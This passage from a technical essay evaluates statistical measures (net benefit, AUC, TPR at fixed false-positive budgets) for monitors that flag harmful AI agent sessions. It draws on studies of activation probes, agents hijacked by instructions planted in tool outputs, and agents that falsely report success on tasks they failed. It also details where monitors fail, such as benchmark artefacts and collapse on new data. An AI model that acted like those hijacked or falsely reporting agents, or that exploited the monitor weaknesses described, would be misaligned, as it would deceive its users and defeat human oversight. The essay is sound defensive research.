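*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the formula to Peirce, who took the profit from true positives and subtracted the loss from false positives. The formula needs no separate term for missed harmful sessions because B already measures the difference between catching one and missing it.

If the test set has an artificial mix of cases, an evaluator can use the TPR and FPR with the real base rate b:

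net benefit = b × TPR − (1 − b) × FPR × t/(1 − t)

*Robust Decision Curve Analysis for Survival Risk Prediction Models* (2026) gives this version and extends it to forecasts, where all three rates depend on a fixed time horizon. For a deployment, b might be the chance of a harmful incident within a year.

In 100,000 sessions, the password-file flag catches 250 harmful sessions and raises 9,900 false alarms. If one catch is worth 20 false alarms, the false alarms cancel out 495 catches, and the net benefit is −245 catches, or −0.00245 per session. The company would be better off without the flag, even though its p-value is below 1 in 10⁵⁴. The net benefit would be zero if a catch were worth 39.6 false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.5%, the same as the flag's precision. A flag used alone has a positive net benefit only if its precision is higher than the threshold.

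### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, t. At each value of t, the analyst flags every case with a predicted risk of at least t, counts the true and false positives, and calculates the net benefit. Changing t changes both the cut-off and the weight on false positives, but for a yes-or-no flag it changes only the weight.

Two reference lines show the net benefit of decisions made without a model. "Flag none" has a net benefit of zero at every threshold. "Flag all" has a TPR and FPR of 1, so its net benefit is b − (1 − b) × t/(1 − t). This equals b, the highest net benefit any flag can have, at a threshold of zero, and falls to zero where t equals b, which is 1% in the company's 100,000 sessions. At any higher threshold, flagging every session is worse than flagging none.

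The best policy at a given threshold is the one with the highest line. Comparing heights at different thresholds is less useful. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that net benefit sets the value of a correct positive at 1 and of a correct negative at t/(1 − t), so their relative value changes with the threshold t.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the ADNEX model as an example. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. The model put 578 women above the threshold, 414 with malignant tumours and 164 with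 benign ones, so its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443. Giving every woman advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428.

That difference of 0.015 is easier to understand as a number of operations. The model would spare 296 women with benign tumours the advanced surgery, but it would miss 20 malignant tumours. If one missed malignant tumour counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 misses cancel out 180 of the spared operations. That leaves a net 116 spared operations, or 13 for every 100 women.

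A higher AUC does not guarantee better decisions. Vickers and colleagues describe a comparison of two models for predicting prostate cancer in men who were candidates for a biopsy. One had an AUC of 0.67 and some miscalibration, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. Neither did better than a biopsy for every man unless the risk threshold for a biopsy was above 30%, and few men would agree to a biopsy only if their risk of cancer was that high.

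### A signal that raises the NRI and lowers net benefit

Suppose the company's monitor catches half of the 1,000 harmful sessions with a false positive rate of 1%. An engineer adds a new signal, which raises the TPR from 0.50 to 0.60 and the FPR from 0.01 to 0.05. The two-category NRI is 0.10 − 0.04, or +0.06. In sessions, the signal brings 100 more catches and 3,960 more false alarms. If one catch is worth 20 false alarms, the change in net benefit is

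100/100,000 − (3,960/100,000)/20 = −0.00098

per session, a loss equivalent to 98 catches.

The table gives the net benefit at several thresholds, multiplied by 100,000 so that the unit is one catch. Both versions of the monitor keep the same operating point at every threshold.

| Threshold | False alarms worth one catch | Flag all | Monitor alone | Monitor with new signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
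| 0.5% | 199 | 503 | 495 | 575 |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 490 | 550 |
| 2% | 49 | −1,020 | 480 | 499 |
| 4.8% | 20 | −3,950 | 451 | 353 |
| 10% | 9 | −10,000 | 390 | 50 |

The new signal is better if a catch is worth more than 39.6 false alarms. The NRI of +0.06 is consistent with the row for 1%, where the gain is 60 catches per 1,000 harmful sessions, because the NRI weights harmful and harmless sessions equally as groups, which amounts to valuing a catch at 99 false alarms. This implied value rises as the harm becomes rarer. Cook similarly notes that if one person in 2,000 has a disease, a threshold set at that base rate implies that missing a case is about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

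An evaluator could also get the wrong answer from net benefit by using a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions. At 20 to 1, the new signal would then appear to raise net benefit by 0.049 per session. Using the real base rate in the formula corrects this.

The new signal may still be useful despite the loss, because the company may be using it badly. If the company flags a session whenever either the monitor or the new signal fires, the extra 4,060 flagged sessions have an average risk of 2.5%. A well-calibrated model that combined both signals would put most of these below a threshold of 4.8%. The Neyman–Pearson argument that extra information can't lower the ROC curve also applies to expected net benefit, provided the company uses the true risks and the right threshold.

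The gain in catches doesn't prove that the signal is useful either. If the old monitor's scores follow the normal model used earlier, its TPR of 50% at an FPR of 1% corresponds to an AUC of 0.95, and it would catch 75% of harmful sessions if its cut-off were loosened to an FPR of 5%. The monitor with the new signal catches 60%.

### Alarm budgets

Some operators can't agree on what a missed harm costs. They can instead set an alarm budget and choose the flag that catches the most harmful cases within it:

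maximise TPR, subject to FPR ≤ α

Here α is the highest tolerable FPR, and it is the only number the operators have to agree on.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, recommend this approach to conferences and journals that want to detect prohibited uses of AI by authors and peer reviewers. A false alarm can lead to an integrity investigation of someone who followed the rules. They argue that a venue should fix the false positive rate it will tolerate before it sees any cases, since that is the only time it can choose the number honestly. Evaluators should then report the TPR at that rate, because the AUC alone doesn't show how many false accusations the venue tolerates or how many violations it would detect. A venue can tolerate a higher false positive rate for a flag that only prompts a low-stakes reading than for one that can get a paper rejected. They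 also point out that when violations are rare, even a detector with a strong operating point flags more compliant authors than violating ones.

Choosing a budget also implies a judgment about how many false alarms a catch is worth. For the monitor from the discrimination section, which has an AUC of 0.85, the least suspicious session that reviewers open at an FPR of 1% has a 9.5% risk of being harmful. Stopping there makes sense only if a catch is worth no more than about 10 false alarms. If it is worth 20, the company should accept an FPR of 3.4%, which would raise the TPR from 19.5% to 36%. The same 1% budget would imply that a catch is worth 97 false alarms at a base rate of 0.1%, and less than one at a base rate of 10%.

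Van Calster and colleagues therefore see no decision-analytic basis for requiring a minimum sensitivity or specificity. Their objection is weaker when staff time limits the number of reviews. A team with time for 1,200 reviews has to choose the best 1,200 cases, however much a catch is worth. The implied trade-off between reviews and catches then helps its manager decide whether to hire more reviewers.

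### Partial AUC

A single operating point can be too narrow a basis for comparison if the budget is likely to change, while the full AUC includes false positive rates that no team would accept. The partial AUC is a compromise. It is the area under only part of the ROC curve, usually from an FPR of zero up to the highest tolerable rate α:

partial AUC = ∫₀^α TPR(f) df

where f is the false positive rate. Dividing by α gives the average TPR over that range. With α equal to 1, this is the full AUC.

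The discrimination section described a weak continuous signal and a rarely firing flag that raise the monitor's AUC by almost the same amount. The flag raises the partial AUC at low FPRs by more. Over FPRs from 0 to 1%, the monitor alone has an average TPR of about 12.5%. The weak signal raises it to about 14%, and the rare flag raises it to about 19%.

It still gives every FPR within the range equal weight, and someone has to choose where the range ends. Van Calster and colleagues object that this choice indirectly accounts for the harm from errors without stating how large that harm is. They prefer separate measures for discrimination and decisions.

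### What the STRATOS group recommends

Van Calster and colleagues wrote their guidance for STRATOS, an international initiative that advises researchers on statistical methods. The journal version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*. Its authors include Vickers, Kerr and Steyerberg, whose work on added predictors the earlier sections describe.

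The group assessed 32 measures against two criteria. First, a measure should be proper, like the Brier score, meaning that incorrect probabilities can't be expected to improve it. Second, it should either measure only statistical performance or correctly account for the consequences of errors, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and fourteen met one. Only the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, met neither.

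The guidance recommends reporting four essentials: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks in cases and non-cases. The 2024 version also evaluates the other measures.

| Measure | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | Recommended | Measures discrimination with a clear interpretation |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | Inadvisable | Ignores true negatives and depends on the base rate |
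| Partial AUC | Inadvisable | Mixes discrimination with the cost of errors |
| NRI | Invalid | Improper |
| Discrimination slope | Inadvisable | Improper |
| TPR and FPR | Optional | Descriptive, if reported together |

The IDI isn't on the group's list, but it is the change in the discrimination slope, so the objection applies to it as well.

The precision–recall curve plots precision against TPR at every cut-off. Many machine-learning researchers prefer it to the ROC curve when harmful cases are rare, because they think the AUC then looks too favourable. Van Calster and colleagues reply that the areas under the two curves measure different things, and that the rarity of harmful cases does not determine how serious each error is. They limit this criticism to medical decisions and accept that true negatives may be largely irrelevant in some other applications. Precision at the chosen cut-off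 still helps a team reviewing agent sessions plan its workload.

The ADNEX study shows why the group is so strict about improper measures. In the study, 23% more women had malignant tumours than the model predicted. Recalibrating the model and keeping the 10% threshold raised the TPR from 95.4% to 98.4%, but also raised the FPR from 35.7% to 58.5%. Accuracy fell from 79% to 69%, and the two-category NRI would be about −0.20. Net benefit, which at this threshold counts one missed cancer as much as nine unnecessary operations, rose slightly from 0.443 to 0.444. By that measure the recalibrated model was marginally better, although accuracy and the NRI made it look much worse.

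The guidance mainly covers judging a single model rather than the value of adding a signal. For comparing models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend the same core measures and say that proper overall measures, such as the Brier score, become more useful.

### Disputed costs and changing thresholds

One objection to net benefit is that nobody knows the size of the benefits and harms it weighs. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* says that profit and loss are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* acknowledges that the ratio of profit to loss is usually subjective and varies from one doctor or patient to another.

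*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* argues that every use of a risk score needs a threshold. If a model estimates a man's risk of cancer at 40% and nobody can say whether that is high or low, the model can't help him decide about a biopsy. Refusing to state how missed cancers should be weighed against unnecessary biopsies doesn't avoid the problem, because any cut-off implies a weighting.

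Analysts also don't need to know exactly how many false alarms a catch is worth. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the model did better than both reference policies across that range. In the company's case, people only have to agree whether a catch is worth more or less than about 40 false alarms. But if the security team says 100 and the support team says 20, the security team should want the new signal and the support team should not. More data on the signal's accuracy wouldn't settle this disagreement.

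*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) suggests averaging performance over the relevant range of thresholds when costs are uncertain. It shows that the Brier score is a weighted average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, most of which may be irrelevant to the decision. Averaging over a narrower range makes more sense, but the choice of range can still determine whether the new signal looks better or worse. With every threshold weighted equally, the new signal gains an average of 19 catches per 100,000 sessions over thresholds from 1% to 3%, but loses an average of 23 over thresholds from 1% to 5%.

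Thresholds can also change after the evaluation. If better software cut the company's review time from ten minutes to one, the threshold would fall from 4.8% to 0.5%, and the rejected signal would be worth 81 catches per 100,000 sessions. If reviewers could prevent only half of the repair work, the threshold would double to 9.5%. A decision curve with a wide enough range already covers such changes, but net benefit at a single threshold would have to be recalculated.

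The formula also leaves out the resources needed to run the flag. Van Calster and colleagues suggest interpreting a small gain with the test trade-off, which is 1 divided by the increase in net benefit. It is the number of cases that have to be tested for each additional net catch. The uncorrelated signal in the discrimination section caught 24 more harmful sessions with no extra false alarms, so its test trade-off is about 4,200. A company that needs a second language model to read every session can then decide whether one more catch is worth 4,200 readings.

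### Sampling error in net benefit

Net benefit is estimated from a sample, but Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that many thousands of papers have presented decision curves without any measure of uncertainty. Methods for calculating that uncertainty have existed for years. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* recommends choosing a few key thresholds and bootstrapping a 95% confidence interval for the difference in net benefit at each one.

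Vickers and colleagues nevertheless oppose requiring a statistically significant difference. They give the example of a traveller choosing between two buses to the station, one of which was on time for 70% of past journeys and the other for 67%. The traveller has to take one of them, and should take the first even if the difference isn't significant. Likewise, a doctor seeing a patient has to decide whether to order a biopsy, and should follow the policy with the highest expected benefit.

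Their hypothetical biopsy study shows how large a sample would have to be if significance were required. Among 600 men, about a quarter of whom had high-grade cancer, the model had a net benefit of 0.1674 at a threshold of 10%, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. This is equivalent to avoiding 9 biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers, but the p-value was 0.058. A study with reasonable power would have to be four or five times as large at this threshold and about 20 times as large at 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 men would not be enough.

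Kerr and colleagues disagree. According to Vickers and colleagues, Kerr's group argues that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat nobody. Vickers's group does accept that uncertainty matters when deciding whether to do more research. If the confidence interval includes substantial harm, they would use the model for now and collect more data.

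Their argument is strongest when the decision can't wait and the calculation includes every drawback. A company with a working monitor can often keep it for another month while it labels more sessions, and installing a new flag takes effort that the formula omits. Choosing the best of fifty candidate signals by estimated net benefit also favours signals that happened to do well in the sample, so the winner's true benefit will probably be smaller than its estimate. Testing the winner on fresh sessions would correct for this without requiring a significant result.

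## Whether a high AUC means good detection in AI monitors

If the monitor with the higher AUC always caught more harmful sessions within the alarm budget, a team could compare monitors by AUC and choose a cut-off later. Several 2026 evaluations of AI monitors report both the AUC and the detection rate at a fixed cut-off, so readers can check whether this holds.

### Activation probes in four settings

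Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. Each of the four settings had three monitors. The observable monitor reads only what an outsider could see, such as the user's request and the agent's actions so far. The activation monitor is the probe. The joint monitor combines the two, so the difference between the observable and joint monitors is the increment from adding the probe. (A model computes its activations from the text, so they hold no information that the full text lacks, but a probe can still pick up what a simple text classifier misses.)

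In the first setting, the monitors had to recognise inputs that describe high-stakes situations. In the second, they had to predict, before a small Llama model had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. The third was AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in the text an agent's tools return, and the monitors had to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. The last was ST-WebAgentBench, where they had to predict whether an agent using customer-management software would fail its task.

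Before running the test, Gao used separate calibration cases to set cut-offs for false positive rate (FPR) limits of 5% and 10%. The selection rule aimed to keep the FPR within each limit with 95% confidence, so the actual FPR was often much lower than the limit.

| Setting | Monitor | AUC | TPR, 5% budget | Actual FPR | TPR, 10% budget | Actual FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Observable | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 5.0% |
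| | Activation | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| | Joint | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal prediction | Observable | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 74.1% | 11.8% |
| | Activation | 0.934 | 71.9% | 1.8% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| | Joint | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | Observable | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| | Activation | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
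| | Joint | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |

On high-stakes inputs, adding the probe raised the AUC by less than 0.02 but raised the TPR at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15 to 43). On refusal prediction, the AUC rose twice as much, by 0.036, but the TPR rose by only 11 points. On AgentDojo, the AUC rose by 0.013 and the TPR fell. Someone who judged by AUC gains alone would rank the first two settings in the wrong order and expect a small improvement on AgentDojo.

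However, these comparisons are at different FPRs. The FPRs for high-stakes inputs are consistent with a test set of 302 harmless inputs, which would mean one false alarm for the observable monitor and two for the joint monitor. A fairer comparison uses the observable monitor's looser cut-off, where it caught 66.6% of high-stakes inputs with 15 false alarms. The joint monitor caught a similar share, 64.2%, with two. The improvement is therefore large and not a by-product of the cut-offs.

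The AgentDojo result is much weaker evidence. TPR fell because the joint monitor detected one of 38 cases where the observable monitor detected two, but the joint monitor also raised no false alarms where the observable monitor raised two. At the 10% budget, the two monitors caught the same 22 cases and each raised 15 false alarms. The rise in AUC is no more reliable, since cross-validation on the training cases before the test had given the joint monitor a lower AUC than the observable one (0.888 against 0.902). The probe most likely had no measurable effect on ranking or detection.

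On AgentDojo, a probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% budget. This isn't a fair test of the AUC, because the AUC measures how well the probe ranks single attempts by the agent, while the detection rate covers cases of ten attempts each. One alarm on a safe attempt is enough to count as a false alarm for the case. Gao therefore leaves this pair out of the plot of AUC against TPR.

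On ST-WebAgentBench, the AUC rose from 0.850 to 0.871, but the monitors raised no alarms. There was enough data to calculate an AUC, but there were too few independent calibration cases to set a cut-off for either budget.

Gao had required a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets, and no monitor reached it, although the paper describes this as a project rule, not a universal standard. Gao does not claim that activation probes fail, since they clearly helped in two settings. The analyses of those settings were retrospective, because earlier results on the same benchmarks were already known. The refusal test also shared 207 of its 969 requests with the training data, but on the other 762 the joint monitor still raised the TPR at the 5% budget from 62% to 71%. Independent replication would be valuable because the study has a single author and its audit recalculates the results from saved scores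 without rerunning the models.

### How ROC curves produce these patterns

On high-stakes inputs, a 26-point rise in the true positive rate across less than 7% of the false positive rate range would account for the entire AUC gain, even if the rest of the ROC curve stayed the same.

The effect of an AUC gain also depends on the baseline AUC. In the normal model from the discrimination section, where harmful and harmless scores have equal spread, raising the AUC from 0.940 to 0.957 raises the TPR from 30% to 39% at an FPR of 0.33%, which is a good reason not to dismiss the probe.

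In that model, a higher AUC always means a higher TPR at every FPR, because the curves never cross. Real curves can cross if harmful sessions vary more or less than harmless ones. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful scores have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. Then

TPR = Φ((m − z) / s)

AUC = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

where z is the cut-off that gives the chosen FPR. The table compares three monitors with different values of s.

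| s | m | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 20% FPR | TPR at 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.83 | 46% | 60% | 74% | 86% |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.85 | 19.5% | 43% | 73% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 1.6% | 22% | 80% | 99% |

With s = 2, some harmful sessions are blatant and others look innocent. The monitor catches the blatant ones with very few false alarms but needs a very loose cut-off to catch the rest. With s = 0.5, nearly every harmful session looks slightly suspicious, but hardly any look very suspicious. That monitor has the highest AUC but is almost useless to a team that can tolerate only a 1% FPR.

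The same mechanism explains an exploratory result on refusal prediction. Gao trained a probe to maximise the partial AUC below an FPR of 10% instead of the full AUC. The AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the actual FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The new curve must be higher around those FPRs and lower elsewhere. An average loss of less than two percentage points of TPR across FPRs above 10% would be enough to lower the AUC by this much.

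This is the study's clearest evidence for judging monitors at their operating point, since selecting by AUC would have rejected the better monitor for that budget. But the probe was trained after the test results were known. A separate version aimed at the 5% budget also lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%, so training for a narrow range of FPRs evidently doesn't guarantee better detection there.

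A monitor with a higher AUC often detects more as well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares ways of detecting agents that report success on a task they have failed. A small classifier trained on the structure of each session had a higher AUC than language models used as judges, and it also caught more of the false successes. When each method flagged 5% of sessions, the classifier caught 51% of them and the strongest judge caught 6%, barely more than the 5% expected from random flagging. When each flagged 10%, the classifier caught 72% and the strongest judge caught 13%.

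The forum post *PSA* recommends that researchers who build classifiers for misaligned behaviour report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plot the ROC curve with logarithmic axes. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much space as the range from 10% to 100%, so two curves that differ only at low FPRs no longer look identical.

### Precision when attacks are rare

The first section showed how precision falls with the base rate, b. In n sessions, a monitor raises n × b × TPR true alarms and n × (1 − b) × FPR false ones. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives the odds that an alarm is real:

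precision / (1 − precision) = [b / (1 − b)] × [TPR / FPR]

The first factor depends on where a company uses the monitor, and the second on how well the monitor separates the cases. If attacks become ten times rarer, the monitor needs a roughly tenfold lower FPR to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks. When 1% of interactions are attacks and the defence wrongly interferes with 1% of legitimate ones, its precision is 47.6%. When only 0.1% are attacks, the FPR has to fall to 0.1% to keep precision about the same, at 47.4%.

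*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) measured this effect on agents that had followed instructions planted by an attacker in an email, web page or other tool output. The detectors examined the record of each finished session. All but one were trained on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark. The exception was AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for checking with a language model whether each action serves the user's request. The test set had 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. For the results below, each cut-off caught 80% of the attacks in the training data.

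| Detector | AUC | TPR | FPR | Precision if 2% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 76.9% | 17.3% | 8.3% |
| Regression on behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network on the sequence of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |

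Consider the regression on behaviour and tools, whose AUC of 0.879 many people would call good. About 80% of its alarms in the test set were correct, because half the sessions were attacks. If 2% were attacks, the odds would be

(0.02 / 0.98) × (0.771 / 0.192) ≈ 0.082

which is a precision of 7.6%. Reviewers would open about 12 harmless sessions for each hijacked one.

This result is a strong objection to treating AUC as a measure of usefulness, but it does little to undermine using AUC to rank detectors. Ranking the detectors by AUC gives the same order as ranking them by precision, except for a near tie between AlignmentCheck and the regression on behaviour and tools. An AUC of 0.936 rather than 0.879 also came with three times the precision, although the neural network caught fewer attacks.

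A medical competition shows the same division. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports how 11 teams tried to detect early cancerous changes in images of the oesophagus. The winning team had an AUC of 0.920. At a cut-off that caught 90% of the lesions, its precision was 32% in the full test set, where about one image in eight showed a lesion, and 3.5% with 100 normal images for every abnormal one. Most of the team's alarms were therefore false in both cases, which the AUC does not show. The team ranked first on both AUC and precision at 90% TPR, but another team had a larger area under the precision–recall curve in the samples with the 100-to-1 mix.

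Low precision isn't inevitable. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for agents that break their instructions. A language model used as a judge caught 95.4% of them with an FPR of 5.6%. In a test set where 8.1% of the sessions were harmful, its precision was 60%, compared with 9% for a monitor based on fixed patterns. *StepShield* calls 8.1% a realistic base rate, which may be true of some deployments. At the running example's 1% base rate, the judge's precision would be about 15%.

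Many evaluations of agent monitors don't show how the monitors would perform at low base rates. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven studies of detectors for compromised or unusual agent behaviour. In the test sets that contained both kinds of session, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. Four studies reported a measure or curve that doesn't depend on a cut-off, and none varied the share of attacks. A team would need to convert precision from any of these test sets to its own base rate before using it. The audit wasn't a systematic review, so it may have missed relevant studies.

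Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing a measure that ignores the base rate. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the TPR by one minus the FPR, because accuracy and the F1 score can't reliably compare how easy different models are to monitor. This is sensible for comparing models, but it doesn't show whether a company should adopt a monitor. In the decision section's example, a new signal raises the TPR from 50% to 60% and the FPR from 1% to 5%. The product rises from 0.495 to 0.570, but the signal causes a net loss if a catch is worth 20 false alarms.

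### The choice of harmless cases

A base rate and a published FPR are still not enough to predict precision, because the FPR depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. In the AgentDrift test, 225 of the 825 harmless sessions were deliberately difficult. The regression on behaviour and tools flagged 38.7% of these and 11.8% of the ordinary ones. With a 2% attack rate and the same attacks, this detector's precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult.

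The AUC also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test set. It is an average over pairs of harmful and harmless sessions, so the overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUC against ordinary sessions and the AUC against difficult ones. Adding easy harmless sessions to a test set raises the AUC even if the detector hasn't improved. The ratio of harmful to harmless sessions doesn't affect the AUC, and the common claim that the AUC is unaffected by the mix of cases is true only in this sense.

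Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors that block prompts containing injected instructions. Their best model had an AUC of 0.998 and an FPR of 1.2% on ordinary test data, but its FPR was 31% on harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mentioned security, system prompts or similar topics. A stricter cut-off would not have fixed this. In one training run, about a third of a larger set of such prompts, including some written to resemble attacks, scored above 0.9. Adding similar examples to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts written to resemble attacks, but many remained on prompts from the public collections.

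These were stress tests, so 31% is not an estimate of the FPR in normal use. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends measuring the FPR on typical traffic, or adjusting it to match that traffic, and then reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. A company whose customers are mainly security engineers would need its own FPR estimate, since its typical traffic may resemble the stress test.

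If a detector's cut-off is set for a 1% FPR on unusually easy harmless sessions, the detector will exceed its alarm budget as soon as the company starts using it. A TPR at a 1% FPR can therefore mislead too, although it seems closer to practice than an AUC. On AgentDojo, cut-offs chosen for a 10% budget produced FPRs of 18.7% to 20%. Gao calculates that an FPR of 18.7% or higher would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

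### Detectors on new data

Abbasi and colleagues also ran the detectors trained on AgentDrift on recorded sessions from AgentDojo. Their AUCs were all between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than chance. The same types of detector could detect the AgentDojo attacks when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.996.

The word-frequency classifier's near-perfect score on AgentDrift came from quirks of the synthetic data. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training sessions and 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, a search for five fixed attack phrases had an AUC of 0.998 because the benchmark reuses the same wording. A detector can learn such cues without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.

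On AgentDrift, the word-frequency classifier caught 76% of attacks with no false alarms, which looks excellent on any of the measures discussed so far. With the same cut-off, it flagged nothing on AgentDojo. This result favours neither view, because only a test on different data exposed the failure, and reporting the operating point would not have.

A smaller change can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. When the researchers hid the names of all the agent's tools, as if every tool were new, the neural network's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its FPR rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. The regression on behaviour, which had no features for individual tools, stayed at 0.830. A company that chose the neural network for its higher AUC would have ended up with the worse detector after replacing its tools. Randomly hiding some tool names during training limited the decline, leaving an AUC of 0.794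 and an FPR of at most 7%.

AlignmentCheck did transfer to AgentDojo, with an AUC of 0.930 using Llama 3.3 and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5. Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so these results may overstate its performance. Under its released decision rule, the Llama version caught 90.0% of hijacked sessions with an FPR of 17.3%, and the Claude version caught 88.3% with an FPR of 3.8%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 9.6% of the Llama version's flags and 32% of the Claude version's would be correct.

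Two monitors with almost identical AUCs can thus differ threefold in precision. Part of the difference comes from the decision rule, which flags a session if any step looks wrong. The Llama version's AUC of 0.930 implies that its TPR averages at least about 60% over FPRs below 17.3%, so a stricter cut-off could catch many hijacked sessions with far fewer false alarms. On AgentDrift the order was reversed, with an FPR of 22.1% for Llama and 31.3% for Claude. A team that relied on an operating point measured on one benchmark would have misjudged the monitors on the other.

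Detectors in other fields similarly lose accuracy on new data. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested systems that learn what normal surveillance video looks like and flag anything unusual. Their AUC averaged 0.704 on the dataset that supplied the normal footage and 0.499 on others. The image model with the best average on its own dataset dropped the most. In the oesophagus competition, one team's AUC fell from an average of 0.946 in cross-validation to 0.771 on a separate development set.

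Engineers can sometimes correct for a shift once they know about it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that existing activation probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and proposed new designs that handle this shift. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed to detect misuse of Gemini.

### A study that could settle the dispute

None of these evaluations tests the two views as rules for choosing a signal. Teams do need to know the TPR and FPR at the cut-off they will use, as the operating-point view holds. But estimated TPRs are noisy, so comparing them may not be the best way to choose between candidate signals. Under the equal-spread normal model, with samples the size of AgentDojo's, estimating a monitor's separation from its TPR at a 5% FPR would take nearly twice as many cases as estimating it equally precisely from its AUC. A team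 with few harmful sessions might therefore choose better signals by AUC, even if it cares only about detection at a low FPR. If the signals' ROC curves cross, however, the one with the higher AUC may detect less at that FPR.

A direct test would start with several working monitors and a few dozen candidate signals. For each monitor, researchers would use development data to pick the signal that most raises AUC and the signal that most raises TPR at the alarm budget. They would then fix the cut-offs and count how many harmful sessions each choice catches in fresh traffic, including traffic from a later period and from another company.

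The samples would have to be much larger than AgentDojo's 38 positive cases. If two monitors disagree on 15% of harmful sessions, detecting a five-point difference in TPR with 80% power takes about 470 harmful sessions. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 harmless sessions. Repeating the selection with 50, 200 and 1,000 harmful sessions in the development data would show how much data a team needs before the TPR at its budget becomes a better guide than the AUC.

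## What an AI monitor's new signal must improve on

An activation probe may look very useful compared with a program that counts words but useless compared with the best available language model, so an evaluator has to choose the baseline carefully.

A blood test measures something that the patient's existing record doesn't contain, but a probe uses activations that a language model computes from text, and the baseline often has access to the same text. Gao uses this fact to put a limit on what a probe can add.

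### The information ceiling

Let O be everything the baseline can observe at the moment it scores a session, Y whether the session is harmful, and A the activations. If the model is fixed and computes its activations deterministically from O, then A = f(O), and

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information A adds about harm once O is known. It is zero because O determines A. Any rule h that flags sessions from their activations can also be written as h(f(O)), a rule that flags them from the text, so the best possible text monitor is at least as good as the best possible probe. Gao calls this the information ceiling.

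The probe is conditionally independent of harm given the full text, so its true coefficient would be zero in a model that used the text perfectly. Nobody can fit that model, so analysts instead include the baseline's score in the regression, a single number that a limited program computed from the text. A significant coefficient for the probe then means that the probe recovered some of the information that the score lost.

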